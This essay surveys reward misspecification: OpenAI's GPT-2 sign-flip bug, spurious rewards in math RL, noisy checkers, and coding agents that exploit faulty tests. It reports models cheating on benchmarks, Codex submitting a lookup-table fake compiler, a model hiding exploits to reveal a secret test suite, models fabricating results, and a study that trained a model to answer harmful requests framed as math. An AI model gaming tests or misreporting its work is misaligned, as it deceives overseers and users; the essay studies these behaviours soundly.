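Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations. GPT-2 writes something fluent and kind 70% of the time, something fluent and offensive 29.99% of the time, and gibberish 0.01% of the time. The reward model gives the kind text +1 and the other two −1, and β is 0.5.

Correct signs multiply the kind text's probability by e² (about 7.39) and each of the others by e⁻² (about 0.135). The results are 5.17 for the kind text, 0.041 for the offensive text and 0.000014 for gibberish. Dividing by their total gives the kind text a probability of 99.2%.

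If only the reward changes sign, the factors swap. The offensive text then has a weight of 0.2999 × 7.39 ≈ 2.22 out of a total of 2.31, or 95.9%. Gibberish gets the same reversed reward as the offensive text, but it makes up only 0.03% because GPT-2 hardly ever wrote it.

Reversing the penalty as well rewards the model for moving away from GPT-2. The formula for π* no longer applies, and the best policy is to write the same output every time. Always writing y earns −r(y) + 0.5 × log(1/ρ(y)), which comes to −0.8 for the kind text, 1.6 for the offensive text and 5.6 for gibberish.

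| Sign of the reward | Sign of the penalty | Kind | Offensive | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 99.2% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
| Reversed | Correct | 4.1% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| Correct | Reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These percentages describe the best-scoring policy, which a real training run may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues' policies had not reached it after two million episodes.

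In real text, a reversed penalty would be far stronger than in the toy case. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible 24-token continuations, with an average probability of about 10⁻¹¹³. With β at 0.5, a model that always wrote one string of that probability would receive about 130 points from the reversed penalty. The reward model's scores on GPT-2's own text had a standard deviation of only 1, so their sign would hardly matter compared with those 130 points.

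### How a second flip restored the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues' remark about incoherent text makes sense if "the reward" means the whole score R, penalty included. Putting a minus sign in front of R reverses both parts and gives the bottom row of the table. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty separately. The two changes together turn r − β KL into

−(r + β KL) = −r − β KL.

The penalty changed sign twice, which restored it, but the reward changed sign only once. This is the second row of the table, where the model is trained to produce the text that raters like least while staying close to ordinary English. OpenAI never published the faulty line. Jai and Writer suggest that somebody deleted one minus sign, inverting a variable that the program used in both the penalty and the total. Their guess fits the published description.

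The mistake is easy to make because a program stores both a reward, which training should increase, and a loss, which training should reduce, as numbers. The program will still run if one is used in place of the other. A participant in *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found the mistake alarming for this reason.

### Samples trained without a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also published samples from models trained with the correct reward sign but no KL penalty. These samples serve as a control because they show the effect of removing the penalty alone. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative replaced the human raters. One model continued three unrelated passages of fiction with the same line: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated the model's output 99.97% likely to be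 positive.

So a model can lose fluency without a reversed reward. The toy case doesn't show why, because its reward model correctly gives gibberish a low score. A real reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training text, and it can score a jumble of cheerful words higher than any sentence. If the toy reward model wrongly gave gibberish +3, the penalty would still limit gibberish to 0.8% of the output, but without the penalty the best policy would write only gibberish.

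A further test shows which part of the penalty preserves the English. The penalty does two jobs, which become visible when it is split up:

−β KL(π, ρ) = β × (entropy of π) + β × (average of log ρ)

The entropy term rewards variety, and the other term rewards text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues trained a second model with only an entropy bonus. Its output was a little more varied but still gibberish, and it often repeated the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The model's grammar therefore depended on the comparison with GPT-2, which had learned grammar before anyone introduced a reward.

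By the definitions used for the clocks, these models were broken as writers, although they were extremely good at raising their scores. The reversed model could still write, but it produced one kind of text whatever the prompt. This makes it a much clearer case of redirection than Knight Capital's router.

This case is weak evidence about how often redirection happens, though. The model stayed fluent only because two sign reversals cancelled in one term but not in the other, and the researchers wrote that a flipped reward would "usually" produce incoherent text. They gave the unusual outcome a paragraph and mentioned the usual one in half a sentence, which is a small example of how published cases come to overrepresent redirection.

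### Does fluency always depend on the penalty?

Natasha Jaques and colleagues first proposed a KL penalty for language models in 2017, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), and it is still a key part of training on human preferences. Some researchers who train models to reason have dropped it. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model's average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 54.0% after training on mathematics without the penalty, and adding the penalty made relatively little difference. One likely reason is that a correct final answer is much harder to produce by accident than a string of happy words, so gibberish gets no reward.

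*CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty helps a model stay factual and keep its confidence in line with its accuracy. But it also limits improvement in reasoning, because the penalty on an output grows without limit as the starting model's probability for that output approaches zero.

A sign error in a training run of this newer type might therefore turn out differently. If a bug rewards wrong answers and there is no penalty, gibberish and a fluent wrong solution receive the same reward. Training is still more likely to reinforce the fluent solution, because the model already writes fluently and training can only reinforce what the model produces. The sign of the reward may also have less effect than expected, since some models have improved at mathematics even when trained on random rewards.

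### Training from nothing and redirecting a capable model

In 2020 a LessWrong user, Anirandis, asked whether the OpenAI bug showed that a similar error in a far more powerful AI could be catastrophic. The participant who had often trained systems on reversed objectives replied that a system starting with no knowledge would most likely learn nothing, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed a problem at under one in a million. This sort of bug seemed possible to the participant if a system already knew a great deal about the world and someone then inserted a goal as a piece of code, which the system took literally. But the participant seriously doubted that AI would work that way.

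Training from scratch on a reversed reward tends to fail because low scores are easy to get in most tasks. An untrained network plays chess more or less at random and loses. If a bug rewards losing, the network is already close to the best possible score, so training teaches it almost nothing about chess. Low scores would have been easy for GPT-2 too if the penalty had not ruled out the simplest ways of getting them.

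OpenAI's model fits neither of the participant's situations. Nobody gave it a goal to interpret, and the reward changed it gradually over many small steps. But it was not a blank slate either, because it could already write before training with the reward began. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports that Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that future systems will divide neatly into an objective and a model of the world. He may well be right about what happens inside a network. Even so, developers now usually train in stages, with broad knowledge first and rewards later, and this order is enough to rule out the argument about blank slates.

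A reward can quickly redirect a model that already has the relevant skills. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. On requests it had not seen in training, its rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. That is very little training in which to acquire new knowledge, so the reward almost certainly made the model more willing to use knowledge it already had.

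The researchers first taught some copies of the model a written set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. These copies reached 60% after 60 steps and had roughly caught up with the unprotected model after 120. Written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", preceded 92% of these copies' harmful answers, compared with 34% of the unprotected model's.

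Another commenter in the 2020 debate objected that a reversed goal is worse than useless only if the AI has an accurate description of what people value. Otherwise, the reverse of its goal is just another arbitrary goal. The commenter thought the probability was close to zero, because everything about the system except one sign would have to be nearly perfect. This is a good argument about an AI whose values somebody writes down by hand, but it is less convincing for a trained reward model, because developers work hard to make that description accurate. OpenAI's researchers had done so on a small scale, and the quality of their reward model made the reversed target so exact.

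A reward can also be reversed without a bug in the code. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models learned to prefer harmful advice after training on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was marked as better. Ordinary language models trained on the same pairs shifted much less. The models that score answers may be easier to reverse than the models that write them.

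### Would developers notice in time?

The most common reply to Anirandis was that developers would notice such an obvious error and switch the system off, as OpenAI did. The incident supports this, since the damage was limited to one wasted training run and some unpleasant hours for the raters, and OpenAI never released the model. Shah argued more generally, in an interview with AI Impacts, that if AI improves gradually, systems will probably fail in smaller ways before any fails disastrously, and people can learn from the smaller failures.

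Anirandis also asked whether a reversed system could hide the error until after its release. Shah thought not, because the skills needed for deception take time to train, and the error would become visible long before the system had them. The exception would be a system that already had those skills when it was given its goal. A model that has been through long general training is closer to that exception than an untrained one, but it would still need to conceal its behaviour starting within the first few steps of the new training.

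Anirandis came to accept that developers would probably catch a reversed goal before release, but worried instead about errors introduced later. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, had given an example in *Open & Welcome Thread*. Many systems keep learning while in use. If a programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database and forgets to update every program that reads it, such a system could start working against its intended goal. Gwern added that even companies with careful developers and automated checks have accidents, because every safeguard fails some of the time.

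If raters were reading the output during the run, they could see that something was wrong, but OpenAI's safeguards gave them no way to stop it. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post about the research, proposed a remedy borrowed from Toyota, whose factories have an "Andon cord" that any worker can pull to halt the production line. A similar mechanism would take little effort to add, and it would very likely have worked here because every output was bad.

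An error that affects only some outputs would be harder to catch. Khursheed and colleagues penalised their model for answering plainly worded harmful requests, and its answers to those requests barely changed. A developer who tested it only with plainly worded requests would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers designed the training to have this effect, but a sign error in one rarely used part of a reward could produce a similar pattern by accident.

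The forum participants also discussed a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, for making a full reversal harmless. Let U be a measure of how good the world is, between 0 and 1, and let X be a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI's goal is to maximise X × U, so it does best by setting X to 1 and making U as high as possible. If a bug makes it minimise X × U, it does best by setting X to −1 and still making U as high as possible. A sign error in the goal would therefore change only X. The scheme offers no protection if the error is inside U, for instance if U was trained on ratings with the good and bad labels swapped. U would then be highest in the world that people like least, and the AI would aim for that world whether it maximised or minimised X × U.

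## Language models trained on random and incorrect rewards

OpenAI's sign error reversed GPT-2's reward, but the reward still carried precise information about its raters' preferences. A faulty reward can also carry no information at all. When researchers rewarded a language model at random, its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points. This is surprising because random rewards seem the most likely to destroy capability, since training then adjusts the network many times for no good reason.

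### Five ways of marking the same answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, without a KL penalty. The model wrote 16 answers to each practice question, and each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers varied only the rule for earning a 1, then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

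| Reward | An answer earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matched the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matched the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matched that most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it put something in the box for final answers | 13.8 |

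The model scored about 8 points lower with the random reward than with correct training. This is closest to mild degradation, as the random reward neither broke the model nor gave it a new goal.

To earn the incorrect reward, an answer had to match one particular wrong number that the model itself often produced, so this reward was not the reverse of the correct one. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these numbers were close to the correct answer, and that the reward therefore reinforced largely sound reasoning. The model also had to write a complete, readable answer to match anything.

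The results did not carry over to other model families. Two versions of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with informative rewards, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with the faulty ones. The effect of the same specification error therefore depended on what the model had already learned.

### Habits the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on any of the faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or higher.

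To check whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code was only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score.

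It is harder to explain why coin tosses would favour one habit over another. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each answer against the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the rewards are random, the average advantage of every kind of answer is zero, so the increases and decreases should cancel. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are right, because most of the penalised answers are then right too.

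Shao and colleagues proposed that the cancellation is imperfect because GRPO limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. In their runs, once a probability had risen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignored further upward pushes but still applied downward ones. Once it had fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignored further downward pushes but still applied upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach its upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit affects it, which favors increases. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Likely tokens therefore tend to gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones, whatever the rewards are.

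Shao and colleagues offered this as a conjecture in the first version of their paper and made it their main explanation in a 2026 revision. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens in the same model. Some of their runs improved without the limit and got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had also occasionally seen improvement without it, but not reliably. Results with random rewards vary so much between runs that a handful of runs could support either side.

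Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. If c answers in a group of G are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is c(G − c)/G. For a group of 16, this is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. But the second loss is smaller because there was less signal to lose. The formula better explains why random rewards do strong models little harm than why those models improve.

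### Had the model seen the test problems?

Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for a comparable Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the problems.

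Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random ones gave at most small, unstable gains that faded on longer problems. Inverted rewards, which scored bad answers high and good ones low, made performance collapse quickly. The collapse alone could mean either that the model had lost its arithmetic or that it had learned to avoid right answers.

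*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a later study of Qwen's internal layers, also attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Part of the improvement may reflect understated starting scores rather than memory. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and argued that faulty evaluation had made the models look weaker than they were. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered Qwen's initial score, and that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to that format. Shao and colleagues reported that even a prompt of meaningless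 placeholder text could raise the score considerably.

Leaked problems cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated problems to train copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but gained little from random ones. Copies from a final stage, when developers added selected, task-focused data, sometimes improved a great deal with random rewards.

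The most informative comparison used two copies, one from just before this final stage and one from shortly after it began. Mao and colleagues trained both on the same answers with the same random marks, 16 times for each set of answers. On answers written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. Since the training material was identical, the difference must have come from the models. Gains varied widely between runs. On the earlier copy's answers, the later copy gained only 4.5 points on average, but in one run it went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

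Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. There was nothing to solve in either case, so the instruction apparently brought out mathematical habits that random updates could then strengthen.

Leaked test problems probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can also strengthen skills unrelated to leaks. In both cases the ability came from earlier training, which is evidence against the idea that a capable system needs a correct specification at every stage.

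### Random errors and the order of answers

Most faulty rewards are right some of the time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a right one that should get a reward of 1 and a wrong one that should get 0, and a checker flips 30% of the rewards at random. The right answer then gets 0.7 on average and the wrong one 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but the right answer still gets more.

A single comparison can mislead, because the right answer gets the higher mark 49% of the time, ties 42% of the time, and gets the lower mark 9% of the time. If each answer is marked 100 times, however, the gap between their average marks typically deviates from 0.4 by only about 0.065, so a reversal is extremely unlikely. Training combines a very large number of marks, so random errors can average out.

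Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the general formula. If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, then

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the first a and leaves the factor in brackets, called J. In the example, J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 50% random flips, J is zero and the reward is unrelated to correctness, as with Shao and colleagues' coin tosses. Above 50%, J is negative and wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows as J falls towards zero, stops at zero and reverses when J is negative. Experiments on code generation matched these predictions.

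In one experiment covered by the review, Lv and colleagues reversed the marks for a chosen share of questions. With no reversals, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500. It still reached 72.02% with 40% reversed, but learned nothing at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. So random errors can also destroy capability in some models while most marks are still correct.

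*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is less reassuring about small amounts of error. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe threshold. When every reference answer was wrong, the model scored 8.6 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, and 11.4 points lower on the harder AIME problems. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, so they resembled Shao and colleagues' incorrect reward more than they resembled random flips. The two experiments are compatible if moderate error usually lowers accuracy by a few points and seldom destroys the model's capability.

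A developer who knows how often a checker makes each kind of random mistake can also correct for those mistakes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates these error rates from a small set of answers with known marks. The correction raised one small model's accuracy on programming problems from 9.01% to 10.50%, but raised another's only from 8.55% to 8.68%.

### Consistent errors that training can follow

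Now suppose the checker never makes random mistakes but reverses every mark on answers written as fractions, and that 30% of the model's answers are fractions. The overall error rate is again 30%, but the expected rewards are very different:

| Answer | Random flips of 30% | Every fraction reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a decimal | 0.7 | 1 |
| Wrong, as a decimal | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right, as a fraction | 0.7 | 0 |
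| Wrong, as a fraction | 0.3 | 1 |

More marks do not help here, because the checker scores wrong answers above right ones on every additional fraction. The model can earn full marks with right decimals or wrong fractions, and wrong fractions are easier to produce. If training moves the model towards wrong fractions, the checker's error rate will rise from 30% towards 100%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and consistent checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their two models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. Moderate random errors and some consistent errors that rejected right answers delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English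 words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and its working stayed mostly correct, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3% because once every answer received full reward, the model had nothing left to learn from. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Shao and colleagues had also rewarded the word "python", but in their experiment this improved Qwen's mathematics models, which were already good at solving problems by writing Python-like code.

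The password's effect depended on how often the associated behaviour appeared at the start of training and on whether it tended to accompany correct answers. A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on either side of the correct answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The second checker made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models, probably because it pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

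The "python" model fits both sides of the debate about design errors. It failed at calculation, but it also produced the same unintended result on problem after problem, which is characteristic of redirection. When an error is consistent, training favours whatever behaviour earns the reward most easily, and that behaviour may need a lot of skill or almost none. Coding agents that exploit faulty tests need rather more skill than the "python" model did.

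Consistent errors are also more likely than random ones in practice, because a checker is usually a program that treats similar answers alike. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because of their language, formatting or notation. Language models used as judges tend instead to accept wrong answers. When a model was trained with one such judge, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

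## Coding agents that exploit faulty tests

A model needs almost no skill to write the word "python" or send an empty answer, but exploiting a faulty reward can take much more. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. They had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

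This is redirection, because the error was in the score and the agent could still steer and time its movements well. Giving an agent points on the way to a goal makes learning easier, but it can also change which strategy is best (DeepMind, 2020).

Two older anecdotes are less clear. Both come from artificial evolution, in which a computer makes many randomly altered copies of a program, keeps the ones that score best and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers in this field. In one, an algorithm had to repair faulty sorting code, and its tests checked that the output was in order. It produced a program that returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another, programs played tic-tac-toe against each other on an unlimited board, and one won by choosing squares so distant that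 its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

Neither program did the intended task well, and the sorting program was useful only for passing its test. Despite its perfect score, it was broken by the definitions used for the clocks. So a high score on a faulty test isn't enough to show that capability was redirected.

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a system scores well on its specification in a way its designers did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that this is almost always possible. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other, provided that all policies are considered, including those that act partly at random. The proof does not show whether a trained agent will ever find such a policy.

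### Language model agents that cheat

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it run commands, edit files and act on the results. Developers usually judge a coding agent by automated tests, so a mistake in those tests is a design error in the specification.

In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that agents could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. It detected cheating with simple methods for monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the models knew that users would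 not want this behaviour and did it anyway.

Instructions against cheating did not lower o3's cheating rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reproduces METR's figures for different prompts. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

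By 2026 the behaviour was common among leading models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. In the tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates for five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, so monitoring like METR's probably misses some of it.

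In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite.

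These rates depend heavily on the tasks and the wording of the prompts, and evaluators learn most from tasks that leave room for cheating. The rates are not estimates of how often a coding agent cheats in ordinary use.

### A compiler that could not compile

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked combinations of the same features. The written specification required those combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

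One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The visible tests compiled small C programs and checked that each produced the right output. OpenAI's agent Codex ran these programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and recorded their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it submitted calculated a fingerprint of the C program, looked up the matching entry and generated code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

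To do this, Codex had to work out what the tests measured, notice that GCC could supply the answers, and generate valid low-level code to print them. These are real programming skills, but different from those needed to write a compiler.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, a separate search program that chose which versions to keep and develop, selected the lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. So the faulty test redirected the search program as well as the language model, and it might have redirected the search program even if Codex had produced the lookup table only once, by luck.

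### What the agent could do under a correct test

One could object that an agent that games a test has failed at its task, so the case counts as destroyed capability. The user wanted a compiler and got a program that cannot compile anything new.

To find out whether an agent has lost its skill, researchers have to correct the test and run the agent again. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, did this with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from real bugs that programmers have already fixed. An agent with internet access can sometimes look up the fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor hid the code's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Cursor's figures as reported by gmagazine.

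| What researchers scored | Test open to exploitation | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% |
| Codex's earlier, genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| A database program built feature by feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, run again on SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |

The first three rows compare scores for a finished program, while the last compares two attempts by an agent. Cursor's figures also give a rough estimate of how much skill the cheating concealed. If 63% of the successes were retrieved fixes, they made up about 55 points of the original 87, leaving 32 points for bugs the model fixed by itself. With the leaks closed it scored 73, so it could apparently fix about 41 of those 55 points' worth of bugs, or roughly three-quarters, without looking up the answer. The estimate assumes that the model fixed the same 32 points' worth of bugs both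 times and that it hadn't memorised the fixes it had copied.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol takes the objection into account, because its standard method counts every cheating attempt as a failure. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours by the standard method. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, and the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. But even by the lowest estimate, Sol would still be a very capable programmer.

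*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, published on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, describes a small replication of METR's work on o3. The model had to make a training script run faster without changing the model the script produced, and it cheated in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it must train the model and could not copy a finished one did not help, but adding a single line that threatened disqualification cut the cheating to three runs in ten. The threat could not have given o3 a new skill, so o3 was already able to at least attempt the task honestly. A language model judged which runs were genuine attempts, and the write-up does not explain why the threat worked when clearer instructions had failed.

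The objection is closer to the truth in other experiments. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 24 from 3, 4 and 2. Each model received the problem in one file and the test in another, and could edit both. It earned a reward whenever the test passed, and the researchers separately recorded whether the arithmetic was right.

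Only two of the eight models that started reinforcement learning directly learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic even though they could have used the same loophole, so the design error had no visible effect on most of these models.

Several previously honest models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after they were first trained on about 15,600 worked solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of these solutions, o4-mini had cheated, usually after failing to find an answer. One model eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. As cheating increased, correct arithmetic declined. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, the model that had reached 96% instead ended up solving about 78% of the problems honestly.

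An agent seems most likely to keep its skill if it exploits a test only after training. If it learns to exploit the test during training, and cheating earns the full reward, nothing in training maintains the skill it no longer uses. An experiment could show whether the agent had lost the skill or merely stopped using it by repairing the test and measuring how quickly the arithmetic came back.

Many gaps between visible and hidden scores involve no cheating. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts could not exchange information when a query needed several of them. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. These failures are best classed as degradation, because the agent pursued the intended goal but did only part of the work. METR had seen something similar in 2025, when an agent's code often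 passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combined features. For the database, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agents had the ability and lacked only the incentive to use it. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. Better tests can reveal or help direct a skill that agents already have, but they don't give agents a skill they lack.

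### Do more capable models exploit more?

If exploiting a test takes skill, better models might do it more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different abilities on faulty rewards. The more capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and did worse at the real task, and sometimes this shift happened abruptly as ability increased. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed instead of short journeys, larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road, which kept other cars from joining the motorway and let traffic there keep moving fast.

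Newer evidence partly supports this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further in reasoning. The second model exploited its specification more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks. Some of the original models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) likewise found that, in one coding environment, only models above a certain size cheated.

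These comparisons don't separate skill from the kind of training that produced it. Reasoning training rewards models for passing checks, and some of those checks were probably faulty, so the models may have learned to pursue the score while learning to program. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gives some support to that explanation. During training meant to improve its capabilities, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward when they conflicted with direct instructions. In the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, giving a finished model more time to reason, which raises its ability without further training, had only a weak effect.

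Other results point the opposite way. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, although most of that gap came from incomplete work. AISI's rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, with no clear trend. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, even with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Rogero concludes that the evidence is mixed, and notes that two benchmarks found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other.

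Two opposing effects could explain much of this disagreement. A better model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more tasks honestly and so has less need of them. If a model cheats only when it is stuck, then

chance of cheating = (1 − s) × e,

where s is the chance that it can solve the task honestly and e is the chance that it can find an exploit. Take some invented numbers. A weak model with s = 0.2 and e = 0.05 cheats in 4% of runs, a better one with s = 0.5 and e = 0.4 in 20%, and a very strong one with s = 0.9 and e = 0.8 in only 8%. But if its users give the strongest model harder work, so that s falls to 0.3, it cheats in 56% of runs.

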